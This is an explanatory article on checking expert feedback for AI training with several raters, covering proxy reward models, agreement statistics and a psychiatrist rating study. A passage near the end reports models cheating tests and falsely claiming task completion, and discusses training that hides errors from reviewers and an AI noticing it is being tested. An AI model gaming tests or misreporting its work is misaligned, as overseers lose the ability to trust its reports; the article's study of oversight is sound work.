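# Using several raters and sources to check expert feedback for AI systems

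## How does expert feedback steer an AI system?

Expert feedback is the judgement of qualified people on what an AI system produces. Developers use it to train systems towards outputs that experts rate highly, and to test how often the outputs meet an expert's standard. They depend on it most for work that software cannot check the way it can verify a proof or run code, such as a short story, a treatment plan or a research proposal. Experts are expensive and slow, so a project may have only one for each domain, and that person's consistent errors pass into the system. One way to find these errors is to compare the expert's judgements with those of other raters or with other kinds of evidence. How well this works depends partly on where the expert's judgement enters the system and how it is used there.

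A rater is the person or model that judges an output, and a label is the judgement recorded for one item, which can be a score, a category, or a preference between two outputs. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a training process in which one can trace how a label changes a model. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received proposals for research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Stronger language models did the grading in place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. Ye and Benton call this a simplification of real expert preferences.

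### From one judgement to a changed model

The expert model received a story and a grading prompt that served as a loose rubric. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what raters should judge and how they should score it. This prompt had particular tastes built in, requiring logical coherence and strong technique and marking down clichés and "explicit philosophical musings". The expert model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100, which together form the label. When Claude Opus 4.1 regraded the same story, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. This variation is noise, meaning that it has no consistent direction.

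Training an AI system takes far more scores than an expert can supply, so developers train a reward model to predict raters' judgements and use its scores to train the system. Ye and Benton call theirs a proxy reward because it stands in for the expert's own score. They built it from the same small model that did the writing. In one version, they added guidance drawn from the expert's critiques to the proxy's prompt, and in the other, they fine-tuned the proxy on the critiques, which changed its weights.

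The proxy then graded the stories during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many outputs and shifts towards those that score well. For each topic the small model wrote eight stories, and the training algorithm compared each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four stories with scores of 50, 60, 60 and 70. The average is 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the top story more likely and the bottom one less likely. If a harsh rater takes ten points off every story, the advantages don't change, so the harshness does no harm. But if the rater takes ten points off only the stories with a philosophical aside, those stories score lower relative to the rest of their groups, and the model gradually stops writing them,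 whether or not other readers would have liked them.

The proxy is an imperfect copy of the expert, and training exploits the imperfections. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores for the model's stories had begun to fall while the proxy's scores for the same stories were still rising, a failure known as over-optimisation. For proxies that work through prompts, Ye and Benton therefore repeatedly trained the model until the expert's score fell, collected new written feedback on its current output, and updated the proxy before resuming training. In the story version with rubrics, they had the expert model write 20 new grading prompts, each from ten graded examples, and combined the three that tracked the expert's scores best. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 new expert judgements to check whether the score had dropped. They used most of the expert feedback for these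 checks and for choosing between proxies. The fine-tuned proxies held up better, and Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

Expert feedback needs updating during training because the model's writing changes, and older labels apply to kinds of stories it no longer writes. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, the fine-tuned proxies from the second and third rounds brought the model to full performance, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not.

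### What the loop saved

To set an upper limit for comparison, Ye and Benton trained each small model directly on the expert's scores. This training used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered with fewer expert judgements.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
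|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's own prompt, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with rubrics rewritten from expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a smaller set of expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

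The rubrics helped with the stories but were no better than the plain prompt for the plans. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks. In the story task, the written critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only from scores broke down within 200 steps in every round, while one that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that had both. The gap between fine-tuning and rubrics is large, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because there were only two tasks and one or two runs per method.

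All these percentages are based on scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the same expert that supplied the feedback. A model that recovered 100% of the gain had learned to write stories that Claude Opus 4.1 scores highly, and a second rater with different tastes might have found a much smaller gain. Using fewer labels also gives each mistake more influence. If a project gets the same training from a twentieth of the labels, each label, right or wrong, has twenty times as much effect on the result.

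### Where labels enter when the system is an agent

Stories and plans are single outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as web browsers, runs in a loop to make one decision after another, and works out for itself how to do the task. An expert can therefore apply judgement at more points in an agent's work.

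The easiest feedback to collect is a label on the final result, which records whether the agent finished the task. But, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, training on these labels can reward a run with faulty steps if it happens to reach the right answer. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 agent runs and had two experts independently label each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). In runs that succeeded at questions requiring several searches, 14% of the steps were harmful. In runs that failed at a set of tool-use tasks, 64% of the steps were helpful. Labeling only the result would have credited the harmful steps in the successful runs and penalized the helpful steps in the failed ones. Some harmful steps, such as sending an email to the wrong person, also can't be undone.

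Step labels also depend on the rater. To keep the labelling consistent, Fan and colleagues told the experts to mark an error as harmful, along with every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. The rule is sensible, but one misjudged step early in a run can lead to a string of wrong labels.

Experts can also write down their criteria once and let a model apply them. The overall score is usually a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used this method for an agent that rewrites a user's question before searching a document collection. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained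 their grades. Four criteria came from their explanations: keeping the intent of the question (weight 0.35), keeping the key names and terms (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A rewrite that scores 2, 1, 1 and 2 out of 2 on these criteria gets 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

A language model then applied the rubric throughout training, on some 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so around 100 expert judgements influenced the reward for more than 600,000 rewrites. The rubric made up between 15% and 45% of that reward, and an automatic measure of search success made up the rest. Adding the rubric raised the share of questions with the right document among the top three results to 74.0%, from 71.9% with the automatic measure alone. Bansal and colleagues warn that a blind spot in the experts' judgements (a kind of case they consistently misjudge without noticing)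 can pass into the trained system and affect which documents users see. They checked the rubric before training, but against further labels from the same exercise, and such a check is unlikely to show that the experts were wrong, though it can show that a rubric copies them badly.

Expert judgement also decides what counts as success in test sets. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 human experts wrote 138 tasks with their required outputs and rubrics, and each task was included only after a separate panel of four agreed on it unanimously. *OfficeTown* (2026) used 71 experts in eight professional fields to review candidate tasks. Across 32,274 rubric criteria, they made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split a criterion, or roughly one for every eight criteria. A faulty criterion in a test set can affect AI development indirectly, by changing which model looks best and so which one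 a developer chooses to build on or release.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Once a second rater labels the same items, there is something to compare. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters judge the same items, and the simplest measure of it is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The trouble is that raters who mostly use one label will agree often by luck. Here are two raters checking 100 outputs, with counts that Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use to show the problem:

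| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: faulty | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 outputs, so percent agreement is 90%. But each rater calls 90% of the outputs acceptable. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still both choose "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "faulty" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

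kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low kappa here reflects a real disagreement, since when one rater calls an output faulty, the other agrees only half the time. If the faulty outputs are the ones that matter, 90% overstates how well the raters agree. If both raters had chosen "acceptable" on 70 outputs and "faulty" on 20, and split on the other 10, the raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.74.

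This happens with real labels too. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models sorted about 62,000 responses into two categories and agreed on 97.0% of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because one category covered about 5% of the responses. Three human raters in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) were unanimous on 84% of items in one set, yet Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more raters, was 0.25. Another chance-corrected measure, designed to be less sensitive to rare labels, gave 0.88 for the same set. A single agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. The step labels from Fan and colleagues look more reliable by this standard, with 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. However, the two experts could consult the same reference answers and AI-written labels, which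 may have raised their agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead of agreement. To calculate it, divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtract the result from 1. For the table above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. As *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains, alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters, handles missing labels, and can count two ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

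For numerical scores, such as the 0 to 100 marks for the stories, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items. If 80% of the variation comes from differences between stories and 20% from differences between raters and random error, the ICC is 0.8. A reader needs to know which ICC a study reports. The "single" version describes one rater's scores, and the "average" version describes the mean of the panel. *Better Together*, a study of how assessors grade intelligence reports, notes that the average version is always higher. An ICC can also measure either consistency, where raters need only put items in the same order with the same spacing, or absolute agreement, where they must give the same scores. Consistency is more relevant for the story training, because a constant difference between raters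 cancels out within each group. Absolute agreement matters if, for example, a developer releases only outputs that score above 70.

### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these measures compare raters with one another, not with the truth. In the table above, both raters passed 85 of the outputs. If 20 of those had a fault that neither rater knew how to spot, every figure would be the same. More generally, James points out that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items.

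Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example from an older set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each panel seemed dependable by itself, with its average coherence score having a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the two panels' averages were almost uncorrelated on all four qualities, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The panels can hardly both have measured the same kind of coherence accurately.

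One reason to trust the experts more here is that their scores separated better summarising systems from worse ones, while the crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with the source article. But the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which tends to raise agreement whether or not it improves the judgements. Narayanan concludes only that the panels are not interchangeable. A developer who had hired just one panel would have had a respectable reliability figure and no sign that the other panel disagreed.

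## Why does relying on one expert leave systematic errors?

A developer could compare the two panels that graded the same news summaries, but a project with one expert has only a single set of labels. A label can be wrong because the expert repeats a mistake common to the whole profession (shared error), has a consistent slant that colleagues lack, or wavered between a 6 and a 7 that day (noise). Collecting more labels from the same person reduces only the noise.

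### What averaging removes

Written as a sum:

error of one label = shared error + expert-specific error + noise

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, use this model to compare asking one person many times with asking many people once. Noise is as likely to raise a label as to lower it, and averaging n independent draws reduces its variance to 1/n of that of a single draw. Expert-specific error raises some experts' labels and lowers others', so averaging across experts reduces it too. But this error is the same in every label from a given expert, so averaging one expert's labels does not reduce it. Shared error is the same for all experts, so neither kind of averaging reduces it.

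The usual measure of the total is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between a label and the right answer. If expert-specific error and noise are independent and centre on zero, the cross terms in the square average out to nothing, which leaves:

one expert, n labels: mean squared error = shared error² + expert variance + noise variance / n

k experts, one label each: mean squared error = shared error² + (expert variance + noise variance) / k

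Suppose expert-specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and there is no shared error. The variances are then 0.25 and 1. If one expert rates an item 100 times, judging it afresh each time, the mean squared error is 0.25 + 1/100 = 0.26. If ten experts rate it once each, the mean squared error is (0.25 + 1)/10 = 0.125, which is less than half as much with a tenth of the labels. Nearly all of the 0.26 comes from the single expert's own bias, so even unlimited labels from that expert would leave an error of 0.25. Five experts would match that with one label each.

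Now suppose that the whole profession rates this kind of item half a point too high. That adds 0.5² = 0.25 to every design:

| Design | No shared error | Shared error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, one label | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| One expert, 100 labels | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Ten experts, one label each | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 experts, one label each | 0.001 | 0.251 |

The average of the thousand experts would be very stable but half a point too high. The formula for several experts also assumes that their slants are independent, and extra experts help less when the slants are correlated.

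A project is more likely to train a reward model on an expert's labels for 100 similar items than to ask the expert to rate one item 100 times, but the result is much the same. The reward model fits what the labels have in common. The other 99 labels largely offset a mistake on one item, but the model learns a bias that affects all 100 as if it were part of what makes an output good.

The proportions in this example favor the single expert, because the noise variance is four times the expert variance. Van Dolder and van den Assem found the opposite balance in three competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors made some 1.2 million guesses at the number of small objects in a container. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of people's individual slants was about twice the variance of their noise. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person would then be only as accurate as averaging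 single guesses from about one and a half people. The visitors also shared a large error in 2015, when the container held 22,186 casino chips and the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 41,278, or 86% too high. Casino visitors are not experts, so these proportions may not hold for professional judgements.

A project with only one expert can still gain a little from repeat labels, especially if it spaces them out. Averaging two guesses from the same visitor cut the squared error by 16–18% when the guesses were made at the same moment, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. The visitors chose their own timing, so this was not a controlled comparison. Skilled raters may gain less. In two experiments on estimating quantities, *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* found that training eliminated the benefit of averaging a person's own estimates, but averaging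 across people still helped.

### Strictness, patterns and bad days

An expert's consistent slant can affect every case or only certain cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate the two in *Noise* (2021), a book about why professionals judge the same case differently. In their main example, a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

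Some of this was level noise, the differences between judges in average severity. The judges' personal averages had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The rest was pattern noise, meaning differences in how judges respond to particular cases. In the book's worked example, one judge's sentences average 5.0 years, 2.0 below the overall average. Case C has an average sentence of 3.7 years, so a judge who was simply lenient would give 1.7. This judge gives 4, and is therefore unusually harsh on that case despite being lenient in general. The two components add up as squares:

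total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A total of 3.4 years and a level component of 2.4 years give a pattern component of about 2.4 years. The pattern component includes some occasion noise, which is how much a judge's decision on the same case would vary from one day to another. The study couldn't separate out occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise in sentencing: differences in judges' overall severity (level noise), differences in how judges respond to particular cases (pattern noise), and variation in the same judge's decisions from one occasion to another (occasion noise). They call all three noise because defendants don't choose their judge, so their sentences depend partly on chance. When a project relies on one expert, chance determines the expert's level and pattern only once, at hiring. Both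 then recur across the expert's labels, and only occasion noise still averages out.

| Part of the error | Example | More labels from the same expert | Labels from more independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | A tired expert gives a 5 instead of a 6 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Level | The expert marks everything a point too low | Stays | Shrinks |
| Pattern | The expert marks down only plans that use an unfamiliar method | Stays | Shrinks |
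| Shared error | The whole field overrates a popular method | Stays | Stays |

When a developer trains on one expert's scores, it is usually a more serious problem if the expert scores certain kinds of work too high or too low than if the expert scores everything too high or too low by the same amount. This is because only the constant error cancels out in training like the story task.

### Where a blind spot comes from

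Experience protects experts from blind spots only under certain conditions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) identify two. The work must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. By these conditions, a fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse deserves more trust than a trader's sense of where a share price is going.

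Grading AI output often fails the feedback condition. An expert who gives a research plan 80 out of 100 may never see anyone run the experiment, and so may never learn whether the plan deserved that score.

Sometimes valid cues exist but the expert hasn't learned them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of their cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who had treated only adults might well misread those cues in an infant, and would err in the same direction each time.

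An expert can be generally strict or lenient without lacking any knowledge. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this tendency to a personality trait. Among the sentencing judges, severity was related to conservative ideology and to working in the American South, neither of which had anything to do with the defendants.

An expert's labels can also reflect a school of thought. Judges who saw rehabilitation as the main purpose of a sentence gave less prison time than judges who emphasised deterrence or keeping offenders off the streets. Even if an expert from one school labels carefully and consistently, a developer can't tell from those labels that another school exists. Both positions may be defensible, in which case the developer has unintentionally taken one side of a professional dispute.

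Experts also have to judge cases that they have rarely or never seen. Kahneman and Klein use "fractionated expertise" to describe professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both are real experts, so a developer who hires one based on a job title can easily overlook the tasks that person does less well.

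An expert can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Experts may not feel unsure about the cases they get wrong. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner signal that separates sound intuitions from unsound ones, and that confidence often reflects how neatly the information fits together. However, they note that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes, typically decline to judge matters outside their competence, and that some physicians are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar category. Asking an expert to mark doubtful items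 is therefore worthwhile, though it will miss cases that only seem routine.

### Why the expert's own labels don't reveal it

Statisticians can estimate how strict a rater is, provided that raters overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, do this with a model from educational testing. It predicts how likely a rater is to give the higher of two neighbouring scores:

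log-odds of the higher score = output quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater severity − threshold

A rater's threshold reflects how readily that rater moves from one score to the next. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the rating model to scores that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, who judged human and machine summaries of 639 news articles. Among the machine summarizers, T5 had the highest raw average score. After the correction for rater differences, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters had apparently lowered the raw average of at least one of those two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present this as a proof of concept, and they did not check the new ranking against an independent measure of quality.

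The calculation depends on different raters having scored the same summaries, or summaries of the same articles. With only one rater, it cannot separate severity from quality. If the rater's severity and the quality of every output both increase by 1, the formula predicts the same scores, so no amount of data can distinguish a strict expert judging good work from a fair expert judging worse work. This affects any project with one expert for each domain. If its medical expert is lenient and its legal expert is strict, the system will appear to be better at medicine than at law. Pattern errors are even harder to separate from real quality, because the unknown adjustment can differ for every kind of case. Even with many raters, the model estimates each rater's severity only relative to the others, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

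Agreement measures such as kappa don't help either, because they need a second rater. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had this problem when they tried to measure level and pattern noise in AI test sets. Most test sets in the field did not provide labels from several people, and the publications were often vague about whether more than one person had labelled each item. Kejriwal and colleagues had to collect new labels, and found that noise in them could change estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. A project could ask its one expert to label some items again, but that measures only occasion noise, and an expert with a blind spot may give the same wrong answer both times.

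Developers usually guard against faulty training by testing a model on held-out items, which it did not see in training. If the same expert labelled those items, the test shows only how well the model copies the expert, the same limit as in Bansal and colleagues' check of their rubric. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 treatment plans, 100 of which contain a dangerous drug interaction that the expert doesn't know about. The expert passes all 100 and labels the other 900 correctly. A model that learns to copy these labels perfectly will score 100% on a held-out test with the same mix of plans, although its true accuracy is 90%. A model that recognises the interaction and labels every plan correctly will score 90%, so a developer relying on this test would choose the worse model. Ye and Benton's training loop could not have caught this kind of error either, because all of its checks consulted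 the same expert model.

Even if a developer knew that an expert's labels were highly accurate, they could still mislead if the errors were correlated with something the user of the labels cares about. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a simulated medical study in which annotators decide from patient notes who had a certain outcome. One annotator gets 15% of labels wrong at random. Another is 93.8% accurate but misses 3% of true cases among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. Suppose the true rate is 20% in both groups. The random annotator would record 29% in each, which is badly wrong but shows no false difference between them. The missed cases alone would lead the more accurate annotator to record 19.4% among treated patients and 14% among untreated ones, so the treatment would seem to cause the outcome.

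### How training magnifies a blind spot

An expert's error that lines up with a feature of the output changes how often the model produces that feature, because it pushes the model the same way at every training step. Random errors push it in different directions from one step to the next. Suppose four research plans are equally good and each deserves 60, but the expert gives 70 to the one that exaggerates its likely results. Subtracting the average score (62.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 4.3) gives the exaggerated plan an advantage of +1.7 and the others −0.6. Training then makes exaggeration more common until nearly every plan contains it and there is no longer a difference to reward.

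In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, raise concerns about a plan to have AI agents take over much of the research on making AI safe. They argue that training on human feedback optimises this research to appear correct to human judges. Training penalises only the errors that reviewers notice, so those become rarer, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

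Suppose that before training, 10% of outputs have a fault that the expert notices and another 2% have a fault that the expert misses. The expert catches ten of every twelve faults. Training then cuts the noticeable faults to 0.5% of outputs and leaves the others at 2%. The overall fault rate has fallen from 12% to 2.5%, but the expert now catches only one fault in five. A developer who sees the expert's complaints drop from 10% to 0.5% of outputs would probably overestimate how much the system has improved.

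The risk of relying on one expert depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. On a crisp task, a proof checker or a software test can catch an error whatever the expert's blind spots are. The danger lies in fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they can't specify how they do it.

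AI systems may also make mistakes that experts have had no chance to learn to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer with years of experience of human work might not think to look for it.

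Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can move errors to places where reviewers overlook them, but they do not measure this effect. The figures they cite show that models make errors and sometimes hide them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. These rates do not show whether training made errors harder for reviewers to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch. A direct test would identify faults without relying on the reviewer, then compare the share that the reviewer catches before and after training. For experiments on oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and finished research projects with results that the model has not seen. Only the research projects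 could expose the experts' own blind spots, because experts supply the right answers for the other tasks.

In many fields, later evidence corrects the errors that experts share. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Asking more physicists would not have helped much, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety research can rely on this kind of correction, because a wrong judgement could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

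One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, a group of methods that break work too difficult for people to check into smaller, checkable pieces. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over an answer until a person has to settle only a single point. Bowkis and colleagues object that current versions of these methods assume a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Experts may also disagree about a piece, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Breaking up the work still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, though Bowkis and colleagues consider that an open question for safety research. But if the same expert judges every piece, that expert's bias can push several judgements in the same direction, and combining them will not average it out.

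## How far do qualified experts disagree?

Researchers who asked several experts to label the same items have reported agreement ranging from near-perfect to little better than chance. Three professionals who checked finished work against a detailed answer key gave matching verdicts 99.8% of the time. Three psychiatrists scored chatbot responses to messages about mental health, and two of them often differed by two points on a five-point scale when rating one quality. The professions differ, but much of the gap seems to come from what the researchers asked the experts to judge.

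### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of the psychiatrists. The researchers wrote 90 messages that a user might send to a chatbot, covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with a delusion or punishing ADHD behaviour. The messages varied in clinical severity and directness. For example, one user with a drinking problem admits to drinking far more than before, while another says only that the after-work routine has become "more... elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, giving 360 responses.

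The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rubric and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The ICC below is for a single rater and absolute agreement, so it falls when one rater is stricter than the others.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
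|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
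| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor falls below 0.40. Only about 9% of the variation in scores for boundaries reflects agreement among raters that some responses deserve higher scores than others.

An ICC also depends on how much the responses differ. Most of the harm scores were near one end of the scale, presumably because these models seldom write anything dangerous. When nearly all the responses are similar, gaps of a single point between raters are enough to produce a low ICC. The harm figures therefore show that one psychiatrist's score is a poor guide to which of these responses was worse, but psychiatrists might still agree about a chatbot that told someone to stop taking essential medication.

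### What a negative alpha means

The boundaries factor measures how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. Rater C scored 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as disagreement worse than chance, where the others systematically scored low when one rater scored high.

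That reading doesn't follow, because alpha also turns negative when raters put the responses in the same order but at different levels. Suppose one rater gives four responses 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The two agree completely about which responses are better. But their scores for each response differ by 2, so the observed disagreement, measured in squared differences, is 4. The disagreement expected by chance comes from pairing all eight scores with one another, including scores from the same rater. Those same-rater pairs are close together, which brings the average down to about 2.86:

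alpha = 1 − 4 / 2.86 = −0.40

The ICC for the same eight scores is 0.14. The boundaries factor also has a negative alpha and a small positive ICC, and the raters' averages of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 suggest the same cause.

Jafari and colleagues add that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170). This is weak evidence that the two had opposite preferences, because Rater C gave a 2 to almost everything, including 169 (89%) of the 190 responses that Rater A did not score 4. Rater C had a different standard from Rater A and applied it so uniformly that Rater C's scores are little help in telling which responses were better.

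The other three negative alphas are close to zero, and their confidence intervals include it. Jafari and colleagues report only the absolute-agreement ICC. A consistency ICC would show how much disagreement remains on each factor after removing differences in the raters' average scores.

### Was Rater C strict?

The harm scale also seems to run in opposite directions in the rubric and the analysis. Jafari and colleagues write that higher harm scores mean more potential harm. Rater C gave the highest scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and they conclude that this rater found the responses more harmful and less therapeutically adequate than the others did. But in the rubric the psychiatrists were given, a severity score of 5 means "No foreseeable harm" and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The likelihood scale runs the same way.

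If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, Rater C found the responses least harmful and Rater B found them most harmful. This reading is the more plausible one because Jafari and colleagues rank the raters by overall averages (4.19 for A, 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C) that combine all eight factors without reversing any, which makes sense only if a high score is always good.

After the correction, Rater C no longer seems to have a low opinion of the responses in general. Raters B and C had averages within about 0.2 points of each other on correctness, relevance, actionability and active listening. Rater C was much stricter on boundaries and empathy, and more lenient on harm. A developer who measured only overall strictness would have missed most of this, because the differences partly cancel out in the average.

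### Different outlooks or an ambiguous rubric?

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three coherent outlooks. Rater A put safety first, began by asking "could this hurt someone?" and generally gave good ratings to responses that avoided active harm. Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Rater C emphasised cultural context and that a chatbot cannot determine who is reading, how isolated they are or whom they might turn to.

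The interviews explain why the raters differed on boundaries. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible. They argue that more discussion would not have settled the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a professional conviction.

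But the rubric may have made this dispute look larger than it was. It describes a 2 as a response with no disclaimer that "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as one that clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when the user needs it. Neither description fits a response that has no disclaimer but does not overstep and sensibly recommends a doctor, and many responses were probably like this. Rater C could mark them down for the missing disclaimer while Rater A marked them up for the referral. If the researchers had asked separately whether the response identified itself as an AI and whether it recommended help where needed, the psychiatrists might have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much the disclaimer matters, but readers could have seen that this was the source of the dispute.

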